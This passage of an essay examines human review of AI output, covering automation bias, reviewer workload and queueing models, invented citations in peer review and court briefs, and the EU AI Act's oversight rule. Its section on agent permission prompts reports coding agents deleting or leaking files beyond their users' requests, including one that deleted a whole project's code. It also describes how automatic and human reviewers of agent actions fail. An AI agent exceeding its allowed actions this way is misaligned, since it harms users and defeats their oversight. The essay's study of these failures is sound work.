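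The visual search results may not transfer fully to text. Screeners can recognize a knife in a bag by sight, whereas reviewers have to compare "60 days" with the right clause to see that it is wrong. The tendency to stop looking early seems most likely to carry over. A reviewer who has opened 200 cited clauses and found no problems may not read the next one closely. Beck and colleagues varied whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, and this made no difference to how people treated the other seven, but ten suggestions are probably too few to show what happens after hundreds of correct ones.

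Rarity might also have the opposite effect and lead reviewers to flag too many answers. People start to count borderline cases as targets when clear ones become rare, which psychologists call prevalence-induced concept change. A reviewer who seldom sees a wrong limit might begin to send back answers for clumsy wording, which would take time without making the answers more accurate.

### Remedies for the individual reviewer

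A common proposal is that reviewers decide before they see the output. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public completed an identification task and could change their answer after seeing advice. They switched to a wrong answer in only 9.0 percent of cases in one group and 3.9 percent in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Switches to a wrong answer were also infrequent among the medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions*, who also decided first.

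But neither result comes from comparing people who decided first with people who saw the advice first, so deciding first may not be what kept the rates low. Participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments also stated an initial view but still deferred to the model. An initial judgment probably helps most when the reviewer knows enough to be confident in it.

Deciding first also uses up much of the time the assistant was supposed to save. The insurer could try a quicker version, in which the reviewer looks up the policy's start date and chooses the edition before the assistant shows her its answer. She would then be much more likely to notice a citation to the 2024 edition, and she would not have to find the clause herself.

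*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of a machine's recommendations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Ziadeh and Knoche also found mixed results for explanations that present evidence against the recommendation. In some studies these made people consider the recommendation for longer, but in another they seemed only to add mental work.

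Recchia and colleagues tested something similar in their first experiment by showing half the participants the model's arguments for both possible answers. These participants moved less towards the model's original answer and were more accurate when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73 percent, compared with 69 percent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second experiment, half the participants received a list of questions to research, written by the model whose answer they were checking. The list did not improve their accuracy, perhaps because many of the questions were not useful. Experts judged only about 40 percent of them likely to help.

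Training does not reliably protect reviewers either. The 44 physicians in Pakistan had all completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output, and wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot rule out that the course helped somewhat. The result fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training cannot prevent automation bias.

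Warnings about specific cases seem more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a coloured light and a numerical rating averaged from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the case-specific ratings together, so it does not show which one helped. The warnings also depend on the other models being right, because a green light on a wrong answer could make a physician less likely to question it.

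The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that seem to affect how strong automation bias is and how long it lasts. The closest these experiments came to testing accountability was paying people for accuracy. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate tenth, which had no meaningful effect. Recchia and colleagues offered a later group of freelancers $15 for each correct answer, and accuracy stayed at about 75 percent. A bonus is different from having to justify a decision to a supervisor, so these results do not settle whether accountability reduces automation bias.

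The insurer could make its reviewers accountable by having them record the policy's start date and the edition they checked. The record should be the same for approvals and rejections. If only rejections required a record, reviewers would have a reason to approve doubtful answers. Similarly, participants in Beck and colleagues' study rejected fewer figures when they had to type in a replacement.

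## When output exceeds the capacity to review it

Looking up start dates and recording what they checked slows reviewers down, and the insurer's reviewers may already have more answers than they can read. The assistant can write 20,000 answers a week at almost the same cost as 10,000. A person needs about the same time to check each answer carefully regardless of volume, so doubling the output doubles the hours of review needed.

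Suppose a careful check takes five minutes, and the insurer has ten reviewers who each spend 30 hours a week on checking. They have 300 hours, but 10,000 answers need 833. The team can adapt in three ways:

- Read fewer answers. The reviewers check 3,600 carefully, a review coverage of 36 percent, and the other 6,400 go out unread.
- Read each answer less carefully. The reviewers look at all 10,000 for 1.8 minutes each.
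- Let the queue grow. The insurer holds every answer until somebody has checked it carefully, and the backlog grows by 6,400 answers a week.

Skimming every answer can catch more errors than reading a third of them carefully. Suppose 500 of 10,000 answers are wrong, and reviewers have time to spend either five minutes on each of 3,600 randomly chosen answers or 1.8 minutes on every answer. If a five-minute check catches 80 percent of the errors in the answers checked, the careful review catches 144. If each minute of checking removes the same share of the remaining errors, a 1.8-minute check catches 44 percent, so skimming catches 220. But some errors take a minimum amount of time to find. If it takes three minutes to find out when a customer's policy began, a reviewer with 1.8 minutes will find misprinted clause numbers but miss nearly every answer based on the wrong edition.

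### Reading fewer answers

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a simple formula for coverage when software does part of the checking. Let m be the share of the checking that software can do alone, V the hours that reviewers have, and D the hours they would need to check the rest. Then

coverage = m + (1 − m) · V/D

up to a maximum of 1. In Gan's example, software checks 20 percent of the output, and people have half the hours they need for the rest. Coverage is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 percent. If the output doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, V/D falls to a quarter and coverage to 40 percent. With further growth it approaches 20 percent, the part that needs no people.

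If software could fully check 2,000 of the insurer's 10,000 weekly answers, coverage would rise from 36 to 56 percent. If volume doubled to 20,000 and software could still fully check a fifth of the answers, coverage would be 38 percent. But a program that confirms a quotation matches its clause has checked only part of an answer, so counting automated checks probably overstates m. Gan also notes that the formula does not describe the error rate among unchecked outputs or how reviewers choose what to check.

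V may shrink over time. Gan argues that people learn to judge work by doing it, so an organisation that gives routine work to AI may later have fewer people able to review it. At the insurer, claims handlers who no longer look up clauses themselves may become weaker reviewers. The effect would appear only years later, when today's beginners reach senior posts. Gan says this prediction is untested.

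### Letting the queue grow

A queue becomes long well before the work exceeds the reviewers' capacity. Take one reviewer who averages five minutes an answer and so can clear 12 an hour. Answers arrive at random, and review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are long. If λ answers arrive per hour and she can clear μ, the mean wait before she starts on an answer is

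λ / (μ(μ − λ)) hours

| Answers arriving per hour | Mean wait |
|---|---|
| 6 | 5 minutes |
| 10 | 25 minutes |
| 11 | 55 minutes |
| 11.5 | 115 minutes |
| 12 | Grows without limit |

The reviewer cannot save idle minutes for later. When several answers arrive together, or one takes 20 minutes to review, a queue forms that she can clear only in her spare time, which averages five minutes an hour when 11 answers arrive each hour. Ten reviewers sharing one queue would have shorter waits at the same load, but their queue would also grow without limit if answers kept arriving faster than they could review them.

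Reviewing slightly faster greatly shortens the wait. If the reviewer spent 23 seconds less on each answer, she could clear 13 an hour, and the mean wait at 11 arrivals an hour would fall from 55 to 25 minutes. A reviewer with impatient colleagues therefore has a strong reason to skim. The insurer could avoid the wait by releasing answers before review, but a claims handler might then act on a wrong answer before anyone checks it.

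### When missed errors return as work

Errors that reviewers miss can also lengthen the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team whose time on each AI-drafted task is

T = r + M · R

Here r is the time spent checking, M is 1 if an error escapes and causes more work and 0 otherwise, and R is the time it takes to put the error right. If t is the mean of T, ρ the share of the team's capacity in use, and c² the variance of T divided by t², the mean wait is

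ρ/(1 − ρ) · (1 + c²)/2 · t

When review times are exponential, c² is 1 and the formula gives the same 25 and 55 minutes as before. Rework raises c² because most tasks need only checking, but a few take many times longer.

In one of the paper's examples, a task takes an hour by hand, with little variation (c² = 0.10). With AI, checking takes half an hour and 15 percent of tasks need rework, so the mean time falls to 0.85 hours but the variation rises (c² = 1.25). If tasks arrive at an average of 0.5 an hour, the mean wait is about 42 minutes with AI and 33 minutes by hand. At 0.9 tasks an hour, it is about 3.1 hours with AI and 5 hours by hand. The waits are equal at 0.76 tasks an hour. The saving in average time therefore helps most when the team is close to overload, and rework can outweigh it when the team has time to spare. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from a workplace.

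Using AI can let an overloaded team keep up only if checking a draft plus the expected rework takes less time than doing the task by hand, and only if AI drafts enough of the tasks. With the times in this example, if tasks arrive 10 percent faster than the team can handle by hand, AI has to draft at least 61 percent of them. If they arrive 18 percent faster, the team can't keep up even if AI drafts all of them.

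The model also shows which drafts a rational reviewer would check. Let π be her estimate of the chance that a draft contains an error, K the cost of missing it, κ the rate at which checking removes the remaining risk, and θ the cost of the delay that her time imposes on everything else in the queue. The first moments of checking save κKπ and cost θ, so she should check the draft only if

π > θ/(κK)

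A longer queue raises θ, which raises the threshold. In another example, risky drafts become more common, the team gets busier, and the threshold rises from about 11 to 33 percent. The reviewer also stops checking sooner. Under the formula, every draft she checks has a remaining risk equal to the threshold when she finishes, so in the busy period even a checked draft would have a 33 percent chance of being wrong.

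Given these costs, even a perfectly alert reviewer would check less under load, so this result doesn't depend on automation bias. But how well the rule works depends on how accurately she estimates K. She sees the queue every day but may seldom hear about a customer whose claim the insurer wrongly refused, so she could easily set K too low.

### Invented references that passed peer review

Academic peer review provides some of the clearest field evidence, because anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. Submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to The Decoder. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 invented citations in 53 papers accepted at the 2025 conference. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. The Decoder reports a slightly different count of papers with invented citations,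 51 of the 4,841 analysed, or about 1 percent.

Other counts are higher. According to Naito's summary in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found that roughly 5 percent of the papers that NeurIPS and the security conference USENIX Security accepted in 2025 had two or more references that were probably invented. The difference between 1 and 5 percent may come mostly from how the researchers detected such references and what they accepted as proof. In language research, *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three conference series in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers were at the most recent conference.

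Careful checking by hand can produce much smaller numbers. In computing education research, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 of 464 suspicious references as invented, across 14 papers. At the field's SIGCSE conference, the number of invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Automated counts can be badly wrong. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdrew its earlier estimate that 17 percent of references in AI survey papers could not be traced, because the software had garbled titles and identifiers when extracting them from PDFs.

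These cases show that several experts can approve a paper with a fault that a quick search would reveal. Overload may not have been the cause, because reviewers may seldom have looked up references even when they had more time. Gan's figures for ICLR, another AI conference, are more directly relevant to workload. Papers have received about four reviews each since 2021, despite the growth in submissions. But reviews have become shorter since a peak in 2022, and reviewers report less confidence in them. We would expect both changes if reviewers were reading each paper less carefully, though shorter reviews could have other causes.

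Research on patent examiners provides stronger evidence that time matters. Naito cites a 2017 study by Frakes and Wasserman, which found that after promotions left examiners fewer hours for each application, they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less often valid.

Weak checking may also change what people submit. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) assumes that reviewers verify a share q of claims, equal to their capacity for verification divided by the demand for it. An author's gain from making a paper look good is then proportional to 1 − q. As q falls, authors do better by shifting effort from being right to looking good, and in the extreme case by spending no effort on being right. In this theoretical model, trouble starts before a conference's reputation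 suffers, because reputation reflects how well reviewers checked papers in the past.

### Agents that ask permission

Agents that edit files or run commands create a different kind of review work, because they often stop to ask the user for permission. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems it examined used this safeguard as of April 2026. One request to reorganise part of a program can lead to dozens of permission prompts. After seeing so many, many users start approving them unread, a habit called approval fatigue.

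*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them, or 36 percent. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often through a setting called "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval prompt did not show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. The two groups overlap, and most reports also involved a fault in the model or the surrounding software. People report unusual and dramatic failures more readily than ordinary ones, so 36 percent is not the share of all agent errors that get past users.

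Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 percent. A high approval rate alone proves little, because most requests are harmless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and included one clearly dangerous command among the prompts in each session. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it.

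The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue and the tendency to miss rare targets could explain the fall, but not most of the failures, since about 83 percent of testers approved the command even early on. The testers had no project of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than people at work. Anthropic published the result while it was replacing manual prompts with automatic review, so it had an interest in showing that manual review works badly.

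Users describe themselves as more careful than that. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them, and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The interviews suggest that people read less carefully when they face more requests than they can read, trust a tool that has worked well before, or rely on a sandbox, an isolated area where the agent can do little harm. One participant complained that reading everything defeated the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

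Three-quarters of the same people said they look more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 percent said they do so when a request is unexpected. Looking more closely helps only if the prompt shows the danger, which it did not do in the 31 uninformative cases.

Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a second model that judges each action, blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. An earlier version missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Wang and colleagues argue on similar grounds that people have to remain involved, because only the user knows what the user wants. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) walked through five commercial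 agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review that they could not inspect or control well.

### What Article 14 takes for granted

Laws that require human oversight assume that the people responsible have time for it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as Naito summarises it, requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems and to be able to monitor them and to detect and address anomalies. Naito writes the unstated condition as

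V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs, L the time needed to review one properly, and C the reviewers' total time. The insurer would break this condition by a wide margin, with 833 hours of work and 300 hours of capacity. Its reviewers could still approve all 10,000 answers, and a record of approvals would not show that they had merely glanced at most of them.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, extended the deadlines for high-risk systems, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* explains. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI embedded in products, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

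Organisations could use the extra time to hire reviewers, but hiring may only postpone the problem. Naito calculates that if review work grows by 30 percent a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by 2.6 years. A more accurate model does not necessarily help either. If AI triples the number of applications to an agency and better screening halves the error rate, the number of harmful approvals still rises by 50 percent. The argument is strongest where anyone may submit any amount of work, as at patent offices and courts. The insurer's fixed staff can ask only so many questions, so hiring more reviewers could be enough there.

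### Reducing the load

The most direct remedy is to limit what enters review. In 2026 arXiv, which hosts research papers before publication, began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. The European Patent Office charges extra for long applications, and Naito reports that the number of claims per application fell after it raised such fees in 2008. But submitters adapt. In a fee system that charges for extra claims but very little for length, applications have grown longer for two decades. Naito proposes scoring each submission on several countable features, capping review hours and making people who exceed their allowance wait. In a simulation with assumed growth rates, this delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone, but the advantage mostly disappeared if submitters learned to evade the score within about six years.

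A cap on the number of answers protects the time reviewers have for each one, but staff with questions beyond the cap must wait or look elsewhere. If the insurer limited its assistant to 3,600 answers a week, it would leave the other 6,400 questions unanswered, and some staff might ask a public chatbot that no reviewer monitors.

Ranking answers by risk lets reviewers spend the same hours on the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose a risk score places 350 of the insurer's 500 wrong answers, or 70 percent, among the 3,600 it ranks as riskiest. At the same 80 percent detection rate, reviewers catch 280 errors, almost twice as many as with a random selection. The other 150 wrong answers are among the 6,400 that nobody reads. These are likely to be the errors that look safest, such as a reply that quotes a real clause from the 2024 edition.

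Random sampling catches fewer errors but shows how common they are. If reviewers used 300 of their 3,600 checks on answers that the score ranked as safe, about seven of those answers would be wrong, and the reviewers would catch five or six. They could then infer that the unread answers contain well over a hundred errors, which they could not learn from the ranking alone. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed combined ranking and sampling in this way. Sampling does not help customers whose answers fall outside the sample, and it undercounts errors because reviewers overlook some of them.

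Users of an agent can set rules in advance so that they have fewer decisions to make. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. This reduced the number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the seven excessive actions than people who decided on every action separately. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and a person had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. The groups differed in several ways, so the study cannot show which feature caused the harm, but it does show that reducing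 the number of prompts does not by itself make people more careful with those that remain.

Approving a plan may suit people better than approving individual steps. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans its agent presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. A plan describes a goal in ordinary language, which a user can compare with what she wanted. Some of those rejections must concern taste or efficiency, though, so the figure doesn't measure how many dangerous plans users catch. Approving a plan also leaves the steps unchecked, and agents don't always do what was agreed. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code.

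Zhong and colleagues propose reserving the user's attention for actions that cannot be undone. Their system, YoloFS, holds an agent's file changes in a temporary layer, lets the agent inspect and reverse them, and shows the user the net result at the end. It interrupts the user only when the agent tries to access something sensitive, such as a password file, because reading a secret cannot be undone. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the task, and only the user's final review could stop it. A user who skims a long list of changes could miss it. The system also covers only files, so it cannot reverse a sent email or a payment.

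The insurer could apply the same principle by letting staff read unreviewed answers but requiring a careful check before it refuses a claim or sends a customer a letter. If 3,000 of the week's answers led to such a step, the ten reviewers could spend the full five minutes on each and have 50 hours to spare. But a claims handler might rely on an unreviewed answer to tell a customer on the phone that the policy does not cover a burst pipe. If the customer therefore never files a claim, there is no refusal to trigger a check, and no reviewer sees the answer.

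## How errors pass all three safeguards

A customer who never files a claim leaves no trace in the insurer's review records, so the insurer has to estimate how many wrong answers reach its staff. Let N be the number of answers, e the share that are still wrong after prompting and retrieval, c the review coverage and d the detection rate. Then

errors reaching users = N · e · (1 − c · d)

Suppose an insurer's application produces 10,000 answers a week, and 5 percent of them, or 500, are wrong. If reviewers examine 60 percent of the answers and catch 60 percent of the errors they see, they see 300 wrong answers and catch 180. The other 320 reach staff. If they examine 30 percent and catch 40 percent of the errors they see, they see 150 wrong answers and catch 60, and 440 reach staff. These inputs are illustrative, and a real insurer would have to measure its own.

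Coverage and detection multiply, so reviewers who achieve 60 percent on both stop only 36 percent of the errors. To halve the 320 errors that get through, they would need to raise both figures to about 82 percent. Halving e would have the same effect if c and d stayed the same.

The formula assumes that reviewers choose which answers to check at random and never make a correct one wrong, but participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment rejected some correct figures. If the insurer's reviewers wrongly changed 1 percent of the correct answers they examined, they would add 57 errors a week to the 320.

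A bigger problem is that the four numbers affect one another. With a fixed staff, c falls as N grows. When e falls, d may fall too, partly because people overlook rare errors and partly because the remaining errors are of a different kind.

### Why the failure rates do not multiply

Suppose that the insurer starts with 100 errors and, for simplicity, that reviewers examine every answer. Eighty of the errors are obvious, such as an answer about the wrong kind of insurance, and reviewers catch 90 percent of these. The other 20 are plausible, such as a limit from the wrong edition, and reviewers catch 20 percent of these. The insurer then improves its search, which removes 60 of the obvious errors and none of the plausible ones.

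| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 80 | 20 |
| Obvious errors caught | 72 | 18 |
| Plausible errors | 20 | 20 |
| Plausible errors caught | 4 | 4 |
| Share of all errors caught | 76% | 55% |
| Errors reaching staff | 24 | 18 |

Review misses 18 of the remaining 40 errors. A manager who knew only that review catches 76 percent of errors would expect it to miss 24 percent of them, or about 10. The better search is still worth having, but it cuts the errors that reach staff by a quarter rather than the expected 60 percent.

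The general rule is simple. For each error, let u be the chance that it survives the better search and v the chance that it survives review. Averaged over all the errors, the chance of surviving both is

E[u · v] = E[u] · E[v] + Cov(u, v)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when errors that pass the search also tend to pass review. Here E[u] is 0.4 and E[v] is 0.24, so their product is 0.096. The covariance adds 0.084, for a total of 0.18, which means 18 errors in 100 pass both. Multiplying the failure rates is correct only if the covariance is zero.

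The insurer's three safeguards probably tend to miss the same errors. An answer based on the 2024 clause can get past the search, the developers' instruction to name an edition and a clause, and the reviewer who opens that clause, each time because it resembles a correct answer.

The covariance can also be negative, which helps the insurer. Suppose that, with the original 100 errors, the insurer doesn't change its search but adds a filter by edition, which removes 15 plausible errors and no obvious ones. Reviewers now miss 8 obvious errors and 4 plausible ones, so 12 reach staff. Removing 15 errors that reviewers tend to miss therefore helps more than removing 60 that they mostly catch. Before choosing an improvement, the insurer should look at which errors got past its reviewers, because it would choose the wrong repair if it went by all the errors made before review.

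Safety researchers often describe layered defences using the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each defence is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. In a 2000 article in the *British Medical Journal*, Reason attributed the holes to active failures, such as a slip by the person doing the work, and to latent conditions, such as understaffing or an unworkable procedure, which can go unnoticed for years. At the insurer, a document store with unlabelled editions is a latent condition, and misreading a date during review is an active failure.

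Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that defences often fail together because one cause, such as pressure to cut costs, has weakened them all. If so, it is a mistake to assume from the picture that each added slice multiplies the protection. Reason's idea of latent conditions partly answers this objection, since a single condition can open holes in several slices. Unlabelled editions, for example, cause errors in the search, the model's answer and the reviewer's check. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, who based a scheme for classifying aviation accidents on Reason's model, complained that it lacks a definition of the holes. This objection is the more practical one for the insurer, which cannot estimate the covariance until it has sorted its errors into kinds and measured how often each kind gets past each safeguard.

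### What a test without errors can show

Since multiplying the separate rates can give the wrong result, the insurer has to measure the residual error rate directly. It can take a random sample of the answers that reach staff and have experts check them more thoroughly than the reviewers did.

Suppose the experts check n answers and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, the limit is

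p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a model that answers all 204 questions of *HALC-Bench* correctly has a 95 percent upper confidence limit of about 1.5 percent on its error rate.

| Error rate to rule out | Answers needed, all correct | Experts' time at five minutes each | Wrong answers a week at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 hours | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 hours | 10 |
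| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 hours | 1 |

The insurer's ten reviewers, who have 300 hours a week combined, would need more than eight weeks for the last row and could do no other checking in that time. If they found one error in 30,000 answers, the upper limit would rise to about 1 in 6,300. The insurer would then need about 47,000 answers with only that one error to support a limit of 1 in 10,000.

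Grading errors and later changes weaken this limit, as they do the earlier one based on 1,000 graded answers. If the experts catch only a share d of the errors in the n answers they grade, the limit becomes 3/(n · d). If they catch 20 percent of plausible errors, 30,000 answers with no detected error support a limit of only 1 in 2,000 for such errors. A test can therefore show no errors because the graders miss the same ones as the reviewers.

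Asking 300 questions 100 times each is a much poorer guide to how the assistant will handle next month's traffic than asking 30,000 questions drawn from a normal week. Even those 30,000 may be a poor guide after a bad storm, when staff may ask mostly about flood damage. A new policy edition can make them an even worse guide. Suppose 2 percent of questions concern a clause that has changed, and the assistant gets half of them wrong because the old clause is still in the document store. The overall error rate is then 1 percent, a hundred times the limit that the 30,000 answers supported.

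After a change to one document, the insurer can retest the questions that depend on it and keep most of its earlier evidence. But any answer might change when the supplier replaces the model, so strictly speaking the count starts again from zero. If the supplier did this every two months, the reviewers would finish each test of 30,000 answers at about the time its result stopped being valid.

### A correction that removed the quotation marks

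Few organisations publish the errors that get past their checks. Courts are the main exception, because judges write public orders about faulty briefs and anyone can look up the decisions a brief cites. American court rules already require human review. Under Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, and similar rules in many states, a lawyer who signs a brief certifies having made a reasonable inquiry and found that existing law supports its legal arguments. Judges' orders seldom record the lawyer's instructions to the model, so they provide more evidence about how retrieval and review failed than about prompting.

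In January 2026, Richard Rollo of the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger signed a brief that contained invented citations and quotations. As Brinsa recounts in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool. He used the tool to help draft and condense the brief's arguments. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output for accuracy, and more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training. Rollo gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the citations himself.

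The opposing lawyers reported the errors on January 27, and Rollo filed a corrected brief the next day. In the order *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the judge (Will, 2026) found that Rollo had deleted the quotation marks around false statements of law but kept the statements. The new brief still cited a 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for the claim that people who manage a company nearly always have a financial stake in its success, but that decision concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and does not contain the claim. The day after filing the corrected brief, Rollo wrote to the court that his authorities were real and supported his arguments.

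Rollo's correction made the errors harder to find because it turned obvious errors into plausible ones, in the terms of the earlier example. A program can search a decision for a quotation and report that the words are not there. Without quotation marks, the same sentence is a paraphrase, and somebody has to read the decision to learn that it is false. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, describes a similar fault in a correction in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a case in Oregon's federal court. That correction deleted the invented cases but kept the statements of law they had supported, and the court called this a cover-up in December 2025.

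Brinsa reports that in November 2026 Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 himself. She did not penalise the firm, because she accepted its policy and training as exceptional circumstances. A court can reasonably treat a policy as evidence that a firm took care. But the policy could improve accuracy only through the reading it led people to do, and the experienced lawyer whose review it required had not checked the citations.

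### Three checks and no careful reading

*Lifetime Well LLC v. ibspot.com Inc* (Kearney, 2026), a federal ruling from Pennsylvania, describes a brief with more reviewers. An online retailer had hired Yen-Yi Anderson, a New York lawyer. Anderson was not admitted to the Pennsylvania court, so a local lawyer, Jeffrey Goldin, also had to sign the filings and take responsibility for them. Anderson had three business days to prepare a motion to dismiss the case.

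Anderson gave the research to a new law clerk, who used Lexis+ AI and LexisNexis Protégé, two research products made for lawyers. Anderson swore that she had asked the clerk to "double confirm" every citation and that the clerk had assured her this was done. Anderson then signed without checking the citations, and Goldin signed without reading the cases.

The motion had nominally passed three checks, but the later two depended entirely on the first. Anderson relied on the clerk's word and Goldin on Anderson's, so neither added new evidence. If each person had independently caught 80 percent of the false citations, fewer than one in 100 would have survived (0.2³ = 0.008). Staff in Judge Kearney's chambers found eight false citations. Some cited decisions did not support the point, some came from the wrong jurisdiction, and some quotations were inaccurate.

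The first check may not have been independent of the AI tools either. When Anderson asked the clerk to account for each case, the clerk supplied a spreadsheet of explanations. Anderson told the court that at least two AI detectors had classified the explanations as entirely machine-written. Such detectors make mistakes, so this is weak evidence. But if the clerk used a model to explain why a model's citations were sound, the explanation could easily have repeated the original error.

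Opposing counsel had flagged only one false quotation in the motion. Anderson's firm received that warning on the same day its staff found that the clerk had used AI in two other cases without telling the firm. According to Anderson, nobody connected the warning with the clerk's AI use until the judge demanded an explanation.

Anderson argued that relying on a recent law graduate's assurance was reasonable. Kearney disagreed, because a lawyer who signs a filing cannot delegate the duty to check it. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that Anderson had to pay $4,000 to a nonprofit. Goldin paid nothing but had to send the ruling and his new AI policy to a local lawyers' group.

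Goldin's own remedy deals more directly with the cause. He and Anderson's firm agreed that he would receive future filings at least 48 hours before the deadline, along with every decision the filings cite. This gives him, as the second reviewer, the time and independent evidence he needs for his signature to count as a separate check.

Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a brief in a Delaware federal case that cited legal authorities invented by AI. The local lawyer said he had received it at the last minute, and he apparently had little chance to object, but he accepted responsibility for its errors. The magistrate judge found that he and the two other lawyers on the brief had broken rules of professional conduct, but imposed $3,000 sanctions only on the other two. Sparing him seems fair, but adding a reviewer just before a deadline can mean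 that every document is reviewed while almost no errors are caught.

### How many cases are known

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It held 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The count is useful as a minimum but not as an error rate, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers prepared with AI or how many of those contained unnoticed errors.

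A false citation enters Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, only after somebody looks up the cited decision, the court discusses the problem in writing, and Charlotin finds the ruling. He relies on referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and his coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. He acknowledges that the full number of fake citations is necessarily larger than the number in the database.

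The database cannot show how many errors got past both a retrieval system and a professional reviewer, though *Lifetime Well* and the CoCounsel brief from April show that some did. Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries on October 12, 2026. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves, who usually have no colleague to check their work, and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries record a professional sanction, as the database also includes warnings and orders to explain. Only 117 of the lawyers' entries name the AI tool used. About half of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers.

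Recorded cases have become less frequent. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and had logged 117 in the fourth when Robert wrote. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and thinks the total is small, "all things considered". Some of the decline may disappear as he finds more rulings from recent months. Still, the figures count against the claim in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions, Incorporated* (Elrod, 2026), a federal appeals ruling from February, that the problem showed no sign of abating.

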